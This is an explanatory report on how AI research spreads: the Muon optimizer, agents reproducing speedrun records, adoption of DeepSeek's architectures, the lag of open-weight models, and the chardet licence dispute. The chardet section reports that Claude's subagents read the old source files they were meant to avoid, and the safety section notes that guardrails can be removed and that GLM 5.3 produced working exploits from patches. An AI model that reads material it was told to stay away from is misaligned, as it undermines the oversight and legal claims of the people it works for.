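The contest's factor of 1.35 for a model with 124 million parameters fits Wen's result for the smallest models well. The disagreement is about larger models. Size alone can't explain it, because Moonshot compared models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, which overlap in size with Wen's. More likely causes are differences in how well each team tuned AdamW, in the data and in the length of training.

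Moonshot used Muon again for K2, at enormous expense, which suggests that its engineers were satisfied with the gain. But this is not a controlled comparison, and nobody has published two trillion-parameter models that differ only in their optimizer. Wen has since contributed two variants of Muon to the contest. On current evidence, Muon is very probably better than a well-tuned AdamW, but a saving of half is the most optimistic estimate.

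### Could AI agents copy the improvements?

Each record in the contest has a known starting point, a known result and public code, so researchers can use the contest to test how well AI systems reproduce somebody else's improvement. Zhao, Magka and colleagues built such a test at Meta from the first 21 records (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, 2025). An agent received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next. They left out one step that only upgraded PyTorch, which left 19 tasks.

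They gave the agents no hint, or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in words, and a text resembling a short research paper. They scored each attempt as

share of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was 200 seconds, the new record was 180 and the agent reached 190, the score would be 0.5. The team tested four models from early 2025 with five ways of searching for a solution, and ran every combination three times, for 6,840 runs in all.

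Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent of the human speedup on average. The best result with hints came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which recovered 46 per cent when given all three kinds. With pseudocode alone, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 per cent, depending on the search method, but with the paper-like text alone it recovered only 12 to 25 per cent. These agents were much better at turning a program outline into code than at working from the kind of description that researchers normally publish.

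Extra information sometimes lowered the models' scores. One record relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that some of the models might not have seen in training. When the researchers gave two models an explanation of FlexAttention with examples, both scores fell slightly, from 10 per cent or less.

Zhao and colleagues also had the best agent try to reproduce each new record starting from its own previous code instead of the human version. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speedup, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. Human contestants had made 20 improvements, each building on the last, but this agent's copies were too poor to build on.

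### Agents in the contest in 2026

Newer models do far better. By early 2026, AI systems had contributed to a few official records, and one system found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a two-week trial on a separate track of the contest. Contestants there may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The company let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 run about 10,000 experiments. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

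The agents relied heavily on other people's work. They read public proposals and earlier records, combined the methods they found, and tuned the settings. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in one part of the experiment, neither agent improved on the starting point. Opus found Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that became part of its record, only because staff restarted it and it looked at the public proposals again. The experiment was also less autonomous than its title suggests, since people intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

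A month later, the company Recursive reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that its automated system had cut the main-track time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a stricter test. It covered 18 models and 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, and the agents had no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human proposal needed 2,600.

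| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. The gap between Fable 5 and the other models is much too large to be due to chance.

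Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated doubtful experiments, returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed additions that no longer helped. For example, an agent using Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration that brought the singular values much closer to 1. The agent dropped the idea after a model trained with these coefficients had a slightly higher loss, 3.289 instead of 3.287. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it doesn't support the assumption that more exact orthogonalisation must be better.

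Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The successful changes all resembled ones in published research, which the models may have learned about in training. The agents could therefore still borrow designs without internet access, but there were no records to show where an idea came from. A human contestant who adapts a paper can name it, but it is hard to tell whether an agent reinvented a technique or remembered it.

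Results also depend on the task and the time allowed. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days on a track where only the optimizer could change, so its 82 per cent result does not mean it could have replaced most contestants on the main track.

### How quickly the gains travelled

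Muon spread more slowly than automatic prefix reuse and the corrected GRPO loss, which each took about six weeks to reach vLLM and Hugging Face's TRL, respectively. Moonshot took almost five months to publish its results with Muon and about nine to release K2. Testing probably caused much of this delay. A contestant can try an optimizer in a few minutes, but a company that chooses the wrong one for a large model may lose millions of dollars and months of work.

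These dates cover only developers who publish their training methods. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually say which optimizer they use, so they may have adopted Muon sooner, or had something like it before Jordan did. The nine months are best read as the time one open developer took to apply a public idea to a very large model.

Few of the contest's other inventions are known to have spread as far as Muon. The contestant who described the improvements of 2025 expected some of them not to work in larger models, and a change that saves one second in a short run may depend on details of eight particular GPUs. Muon was easier to carry over because it is a general rule for updating a matrix and needs no change to the model's design. Even so, its advantage shrank as models got larger in Wen's tests. A 400-fold gain in the contest is therefore weak evidence of how much faster anyone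 can train a large model, although the contest has produced at least one method that large developers wanted.

Agents could shorten the delay by testing published ideas at several sizes as soon as they appear. They now do this well on small models, where one experiment takes minutes. But Moonshot's problems with growing weights and attention scores appeared only in longer runs and larger models, and an agent would need the same expensive experiments to find them.

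## DeepSeek's published designs in other developers' models

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, but it took the model's architecture almost unchanged from DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 model and a detailed account of how it was built and trained. Two designs in that account, a mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention, have since appeared in models from France, South Korea and several Chinese companies. Both make a large model cheaper to run. Their adoption is unusually well documented because developers who release a model's weights normally also release a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions.

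### Using part of the model for each token

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. In a mixture of experts, many smaller networks (the experts) replace the single large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, for each token.

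The mixture-of-experts design is older than DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contrasts the company's version with GShard, a design from 2021. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added a shared expert that processes every token. Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. For example, splitting each of 16 experts into four and letting the router pick 8 of 64 instead of 2 of 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion, with the same amount of computation.

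In most of V3's layers, the router gives each of 256 experts a score s between 0 and 1 and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then calculates

output = u + shared(u) + Σᵢ gᵢ expertᵢ(u), where gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the chosen experts' scores)

Here u is the token's vector after the attention step. If the router picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

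Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the GPUs that hold the others idle. Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adding a correction to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their results. After every training step, the program lowered the correction by 0.001 for overused experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones. Suppose an overused expert scores 0.50 for a token and an underused one scores 0.48. If those scores stayed the same, the second expert would overtake the first after 11 steps.

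### Storing one short vector instead of keys and values

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the key-value cache, the store of earlier tokens' keys and values that a serving engine keeps in GPU memory. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's key and value have 128 numbers apiece. An ordinary cache would therefore hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token and layer. V3 instead multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix that reduces it to a latent vector c of only 512 numbers, from which other matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all the heads:

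c = W_down h,  keys = W_key c,  values = W_value c

A separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share, records the token's position. The engine therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about 1/57 of the full amount. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the same dimensions from V3's configuration. Over 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 69 KiB per token, compared with 128 KiB for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model.

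Comparing a query q with a key W_key c gives the same result as comparing W_keyᵀq with c. The engine can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding the full keys.

The factor of 57 somewhat overstates the practical saving, since few recent large models store separate keys and values for every head. A model with eight shared keys and eight shared values, each 128 numbers long, stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, about 3.6 times as many as V3. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that DeepSeek introduced the latent method in its previous model, V2. In DeepSeek's tests, sharing keys and values made predictions worse than with ordinary attention, while the latent method made them slightly better.

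### The code behind the designs

Another company would still need software that can train such a model efficiently. V3's experts are spread across many GPUs, so each layer has to send every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication. Their schedule, DualPipe, let the GPUs process one part of a batch while data for another part was in transit.

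DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds products of such numbers, so errors build up in long sums. DeepSeek therefore had its program move the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

DeepSeek released code for much of this in February 2025. DeepEP handles communication between experts, DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, and FlashMLA calculates attention from the latent vectors. The company also published DualPipe, a program called EPLB that places extra copies of heavily used experts on other GPUs, and its file system, 3FS. Other projects can install these libraries as dependencies, as SGLang's developers did with DeepGEMM.

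DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and experiments with other architectures. A company that adopts the finished design can avoid some of those costs.

### What Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 kept

Before training K2, Moonshot's researchers tested many alternatives to the architecture of DeepSeek's V3, and the best of them only matched it, according to Shaowei Liu, an engineer at the company. K2 was already going to use a new optimizer and many more parameters. The team did not want an unproven architecture as a third risk, so they kept V3's structure and changed four settings.

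One change raised the number of experts from 256 to 384. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which choosing 8 of 384 experts reached the same loss as choosing 8 of 256 with about 13 per cent less computation. The team also halved the number of attention heads. Keeping 128 heads would have improved the loss by about 1 per cent, but running the model on texts of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83 per cent more computation. Liu estimated that the additional experts made each GPU read 2.5 GB more weights for every step of generation, and that halving the heads saved 5 GB. The other two changes were smaller. K2 has one ordinary layer before the expert layers, compared with three in V3, and its router does not sort experts into groups.

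| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 673 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 39 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Length of a token's vector | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer (chosen per token) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) | 128 (4) |
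| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Latent vector | 512 | 512 | 512 |

The French company Mistral changed even less. Raschka examined the released files of Mistral Large 3 and concluded that it had "exactly the same architecture" as V3 apart from the experts. NVIDIA describes it as having roughly half as many experts per layer as DeepSeek's R1. ApX, a catalogue of models, lists the experts as twice as wide, so their total size and the computation per token are the same. ApX also lists a slightly different vocabulary and narrower ordinary layers, so "exactly" is a small overstatement.

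Mistral published no technical report explaining the choice, but the numbers are good evidence of borrowing. Several teams might independently choose latent attention after reading the same papers, but they would be much less likely to all choose 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a latent vector of 512.

K2 was released about seven months after V3, and Mistral Large 3 about eleven months after V3. K2's adoption time is close to that of Muon, which went from a contest to the same model in nine months. Both intervals include the time needed to train a very large model.

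Adopting DeepSeek's latent attention also created a problem for Moonshot. An inference engine using latent attention never builds the full keys, so Moonshot could not normalise them to limit K2's attention scores. This was part of the reason Moonshot had to develop the rescaling in MuonClip.

### Mixing designs in 2026

DeepSeek added another design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in its V3.2 model at the end of 2025. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step reads only those with the highest scores, usually up to 2,048, or 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text. The method mainly saves computation rather than memory, because the cache still holds every token in case the indexer chooses different ones next time.

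Moonshot developed Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of an entry for each one. For each new token, the layer looks up what the summary holds under that token's key and adds only the difference between that and the token's value. This refines Gated DeltaNet, a published method that Alibaba had used in Qwen3-Next. Alibaba's version decays old information at one rate per attention head, while Moonshot's uses a separate rate for each row of the summary.

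By late 2026, developers were combining parts from several companies. The descriptions below come mostly from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of architecture diagrams and configuration details.

| Model | Date | Taken from DeepSeek | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Latent attention in 24 of 93 layers | Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69 |
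| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | August 2026 | The indexer of sparse attention | Gates on the attention output, from another published method |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Latent and sparse attention in 11 layers | Kimi Delta Attention in 34 layers |
| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | October 2026 | Latent attention and modified sparse attention | Some layers share cached entries |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | Latent and sparse attention in 24 layers | Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69 |
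| Hy4 (Tencent) | November 2026 | Latent and sparse attention in all 78 layers | Four parallel streams between layers |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | November 2026 | Latent and sparse attention | 28 of the 78 layers run twice |

Moonshot returned to DeepSeek's work after building its own alternative. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates from the model's configuration that K3's cache takes 22.9 GiB per million tokens, about a third of what K2 would need. But K3's 24 latent layers still attend to the whole text. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot gave those layers sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, about eleven months after DeepSeek V3.2. K3 also compresses its experts' inputs, much as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra does.

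Some developers test a borrowed design before adopting it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes replacing Gated DeltaNet with Moonshot's method in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 points, so the developers adopted the method. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the model's indexer and a separate paper for its gates.

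Other large developers have not adopted latent attention. In Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026, groups of attention heads share keys and values, as they do in recent models from MiniMax and the open research project Marin. Meta's cache takes 248 KiB per token, compared with 93 KiB for Tencent's. The Meta, MiniMax and Marin models all use a mixture of experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places V3, K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on one main line of development, with many small experts and a router that chooses a few per token. Sharing this design is weaker evidence of copying from DeepSeek than Mistral's matching dimensions are, because the idea has many sources.

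### Designs, weights and outputs

A model can resemble another because its developers borrowed the other model's design, started from its weights, or trained on text it generated.

K2 and Mistral Large 3 use a design borrowed from DeepSeek-V3. Mistral AI says it trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 GPUs. The difference in shape supports this, since Mistral's experts are wider and V3's expert matrices would not fit into them without conversion. A model trained from scratch on a borrowed architecture starts with random weights, so it inherits none of the original's knowledge or behavior.

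Nous Research reused existing weights when it trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B further in November 2026, and the cloud company Fireworks did the same when it trained a version of Kimi K3 to reason more briefly. These derivatives start with nearly everything the original model learned, and they keep any bias or hidden behaviour that the extra training does not remove. They cost a tiny fraction of what a new model costs.

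Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and it doesn't require the other model's weights or design. DeepSeek used a version of its own R1 model in this way to improve V3's reasoning. Companies can also distil a rival's closed model by sending it large numbers of questions. The new model learns to imitate the behaviour in the answers, but its configuration file does not show that it was distilled.

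Copying DeepSeek's code or depending on it is separate from adopting its model designs. A company could install the DeepGEMM library to train a model that has nothing else in common with DeepSeek's, or write all its own software for a model with V3's exact dimensions.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If shared designs let other developers catch up, the effect should show in the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

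By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Measuring the lag at each release therefore gives a lower figure than averaging it over time. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI averages over time and combines many tests into its own index. It put the lag at four months for the period since January 2026, with a difference in scores similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates depend heavily on the skill tested:

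| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
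| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to be cautious about the smaller figures. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data, but this is much harder when nobody outside has seen the questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who studies open models, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that the best closed models keep making new kinds of task possible. An index of older tests would be slow to show that advantage.

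None of these series shows the gap closing steadily as DeepSeek's designs spread. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, before V3 existed, and it used neither of the two designs. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when few other developers had released a model with V3's architecture.

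The designs may still have had an effect. Closed developers were improving quickly throughout, and their rivals might have fallen much further behind without cheaper architectures. Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 used, yet V3 scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests. The designs probably helped these rivals keep pace at a cost they could afford, but there is little sign that the designs helped them catch up.

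### Computing power, data, staff and rivals' outputs

Models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability. DeepSeek kept V3's architecture for V3.1, and further training alone made R1 a much stronger reasoner than V3. Mistral Large 3, released a year after V3, scored about the same as V3.1 on the published tests. The differences between these models must come from how long their developers trained them, on what data and by what methods.

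The best evidence about computing power comes from companies that already have the designs. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually needs six months between major releases and expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot has DeepSeek's published designs and several good ones of its own, so if designs could replace hardware, the delay should be much smaller.

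Such a delay would also widen the measured gap. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each of its models came out 64 days behind, the average lag over time would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with one release a year.

This is a forecast from unnamed sources, and a company facing new restrictions has some reason to stress the harm they do. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 also suggests that design can make up for some missing hardware. Z.ai says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. It runs some layers twice, which adds depth without more weights to store. But the second pass still takes computing time, so the design saves memory more than computation.

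Closed models' outputs seem to matter too. Z.ai had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for its delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes pressure on two methods Chinese developers have long relied on, one for getting chips and the other for getting answers from American models. If Z.ai could easily have obtained the same training data elsewhere, the safeguards would hardly have delayed the release.

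Lambert (2026) suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs mainly on other people's computers sees much less of what its users do.

The effect of a developer's staff is the hardest to judge, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap comes from their number or experience. Liu calls Moonshot a small company and gives cost as a reason for staying close to V3, so the borrowed architecture probably freed some of Moonshot's researchers for other work.

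Together, this evidence suggests that hardware and training data are the main limits for companies that already share their designs. Moonshot seems to have reached a similar view. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued that most open models had stayed near a trillion parameters while developers kept improving their training methods. It expected these models to converge while the gap between them and the best closed models kept widening. Moonshot was explaining why it had built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, so it was hardly neutral, but its argument is consistent with the lack of any steady narrowing of that gap.

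### What closed developers take and keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read DeepSeek's papers and use its code as freely as Mistral can, but they do not have to publish what they add. In Hanson's example, two rivals with thirty insights each end up even because everyone leaks. If only one side publishes, as can happen here, the secretive side ends up with sixty and the open side still has thirty.

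An improvement that DeepSeek publishes helps other open-weight developers catch up with DeepSeek, but it may help a closed leader just as much, which would limit how far open publication can narrow the leader's advantage. Outsiders can't tell how often closed developers use these improvements, since the leading ones rarely disclose their architectures. Some of them may have had something like latent attention before DeepSeek did. The measured lags count only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

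Knowledge also flows from closed developers to open ones. A company that sells access to a model reveals its behaviour to anyone who pays, which makes distillation possible. Staff who change jobs also take what they know with them. Better safeguards against distillation would close the first of these routes, while public papers and code would remain open to everyone, including closed developers.

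### Two views of the effect on safety

Yudkowsky makes the clearest case for secrecy. If safety depends on a careful leading developer having spare time, every published design that helps a competitor reduces that time. If the best open-weight model is three or four months behind and the leader pauses for half a year to study a dangerous behaviour, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model before the study is finished.

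The other concern is access to dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) says that users can remove an open model's guardrails. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public in the source code, but Firefox users had not yet received them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity, so defenders may have had about half a year between the first closed model with that level of skill and one that anybody could run.

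Mozilla, the non-profit group behind Firefox, argues for openness. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says the group began in response to one company's attempt to control how people reached the web, and he sees the same danger in AI. He points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Hanson's advice to narrow the gaps between projects also supports openness, but for different reasons.

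Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims. Anyone can confirm from the released files that K2 has 64 attention heads, and researchers can study how a downloaded model works inside, which customers of a closed model usually can't. Safety tools spread through open source too. The UK institute publishes the code for Inspect, its software for testing models, so companies and researchers can run the same tests and examine how they work.

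With only the weights, however, an auditor may find that a model behaves badly without being able to find out why. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes such open-weight models from fully open ones, such as those of the research institute Ai2, whose developers also publish the data and training code.

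Much of this dispute concerns weights, and the arguments are different when developers share only designs and code. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download GLM-5.3, but can't get that help from a description of latent attention. Designs matter to misuse mainly because they make a downloaded model cheaper to run. Sharing Inspect spreads a safety method without giving anyone a more capable model. A developer could reasonably publish its testing tools and withhold the weights of its most capable models.

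Published designs are more directly relevant to the leader's margin, but the evidence that they narrow it much is weak. The lag has not steadily shrunk, and leaders can use the same publications. Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on a general index in September 2026, so a leader that paused would probably be overtaken first by another closed developer. Keeping designs like DeepSeek's secret would do little to prevent that.

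Shared designs could also give many models the same weakness. A model with sparse attention may overlook an instruction near the start of a long text if its indexer fails to select it. Nobody appears to have shown that this makes models ignore safety instructions, and each company trains its own indexer, so failures may differ. But GLM-5.4, Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's latest large model all use some form of the method, so an auditor who found such a failure in one would have good reason to test the others.

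## Programs rewritten by AI agents

Mistral's engineers kept DeepSeek's dimensions, so anyone who compares the two configuration files can see the borrowing. A developer who has an AI coding agent rewrite a program can leave much less evidence of copying. The agent can read the original, or recall it from training, and produce a version that has a different structure or is in another programming language and shares almost no text with the original. People could always do this by hand, but it usually took too long to be worthwhile.

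One of the best-documented cases is chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, which is how its letters are stored as bytes. Chardet is a general utility, not an AI system, but its maintainer published records of the whole rewrite, including what the agent read.

### The chardet rewrite

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to keep it under the same licence. Dan Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012. Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library in 2015, but the licence ruled it out. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard writing in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could.

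In late February 2026 Blanchard had Anthropic's Claude write a new version. He listed his requirements, which included keeping the same public functions and using no GPL or LGPL code. He turned the list into a design document, then started Claude in an empty repository and told it not to look at the old code. The work took five days. Blanchard estimates that it would have taken him months, at best, on his own.

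He released the result as version 7.0.0 on 2 March under the permissive MIT licence. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the new version was 28 times as fast as version 6, or 41 times as fast when compiled.

Pilgrim objected two days later that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code very well, but argued that keeping authors away from the original is only a means of making the new program independent, and that he could demonstrate its independence by measuring the result.

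### Clean-room rewriting

Pilgrim had in mind a method called clean-room rewriting. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS, the software that starts a PC. One team of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a specification. Another team, which had not seen the program, wrote a new one from the specification. Any resemblance between the two programs had to come from the specification or from the task itself.

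Neither side of the chardet rewrite was clean in this sense. Blanchard wrote the specification after working on the code for more than a decade, and Claude had learned from the same code in training. To see how much Claude remembered, Blanchard asked it to describe the old program without looking anything up. Claude did well at explaining the overall design and the method for ruling out encodings, but it left out three components and got one formula wrong. It also made up names, such as ME_ONE, for states that the original code identified only by numbers.

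Claude had evidently memorized chardet's design better than its text. This makes such a rewrite hard to trace, because a search for matching text can't find a memorized design. The names Claude invented to fill gaps make tracing harder still, because they can remove the shared oddities that would otherwise point to copying.

Exact copying is more likely when the source code is in front of the model. Blanchard went through the session records and listed each time Claude had read old files:

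| Date | Old file | Why Claude read it | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | charsets.py | Blanchard told it to | The period to which each encoding belongs |
| 25 February | create_language_model.py and languages.py | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | \_\_init\_\_.py | To compare the speed of old and new versions | Names and types of parameters |
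| 27 February | universaldetector.py and \_\_init\_\_.py | Claude's subagents decided to | A threshold of 0.20, a table of renamed encodings and some default behaviour |

The last case is the most serious, because universaldetector.py contains much of the old program's architecture and Claude could see all 567 lines while it wrote code, although it had already finished the new detection engine. But Blanchard had told Pilgrim that he began with no access to the old source tree, which gave too favourable a picture of the whole project.

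Blanchard says 510 of the 567 lines were his own. He got this figure from Git's blame command, which shows who last changed each line. If he had only renamed a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote, the command would attribute the whole line to him, so the figure may overstate his share.

Clean-room claims are easier to defend when the original's source code was never public. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to write open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. Claude is unlikely to have seen Adobe's source code. The replacements were at an early stage and only partly matched the originals, but the project suggests keeping source code secret now gives less protection to features users can see. It should still protect things like training methods, which outsiders can't work out from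 using the finished model.

### What the similarity scores measured

Blanchard's main evidence was a comparison with JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. JPlag reduces each program to a sequence of basic elements, such as function calls and assignments, and ignores names and spacing. Renaming the variables therefore does not hide a copy. The tool gives two scores:

average = 2m ÷ (a + b),  maximum = m ÷ (the smaller of a and b)

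Here m is the number of matching elements, and a and b are the lengths of the two programs. Versions 6 and 7 had 47 matching elements, in three fragments of routine code such as a list of imports. The average was 0.04 per cent and the maximum was 1.30 per cent.

The average is not very informative here. Blanchard carried the detection code over unchanged from version 5.2 to 6.0, but the average for that pair was also low, at 3.3 per cent, because version 6 added so much other material. The maximum for that pair was 80 per cent, so version 7's maximum of 1.30 per cent is much stronger evidence than its average that little text survived.

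Copydetect, which compares programs file by file, found somewhat more similarity. Its highest score was 59 per cent, for a three-line file of a kind that many Python packages contain. It also found that the old and new detectors counted null bytes in a similar way and had similar tables of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any program for this task would need both.

Neither tool can show whether the design is new. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, though most people would consider it derived from the original.

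The architecture is better evidence that the new program differs from the old one. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score as it read the text. The new one runs 12 stages in sequence, each of which either gives an answer or passes a shorter list of candidates to the next. Blanchard found similar methods of elimination in encoding detectors from Firefox and Google, and concluded that developers tend to arrive at this design independently. That is plausible, but Claude may have seen those programs in training too, so version 7 could contain designs borrowed from uncredited projects.

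To decide whether a program infringes copyright, American courts ask whether its author had access to the original and whether the protected parts are substantially similar. They first exclude ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires. Blanchard has a good case under that test. Richard Fontana of Red Hat, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said he knew of nobody who had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. But according to Blanchard, no court has yet ruled on a program rewritten with AI.

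### Who uses the new version

Fontana questioned the MIT licence because code written by an AI may have no copyright holder. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which does not require users to keep a copyright notice. According to the 24 March changelog, the new licence applies to all 7.x releases.

Several distributors stayed with the old version of chardet anyway. Beasley (2026), who packages it for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote that he could keep version 6.0.0 for quite a while. The Yocto Project, whose tools build Linux systems for devices, limited itself to 6.x in May and noted that Debian and Fedora were avoiding 7.x. In July, *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026) proposed an upgrade to 7.4.3, but Yocto's maintainers rejected it because the licence dispute had not changed.

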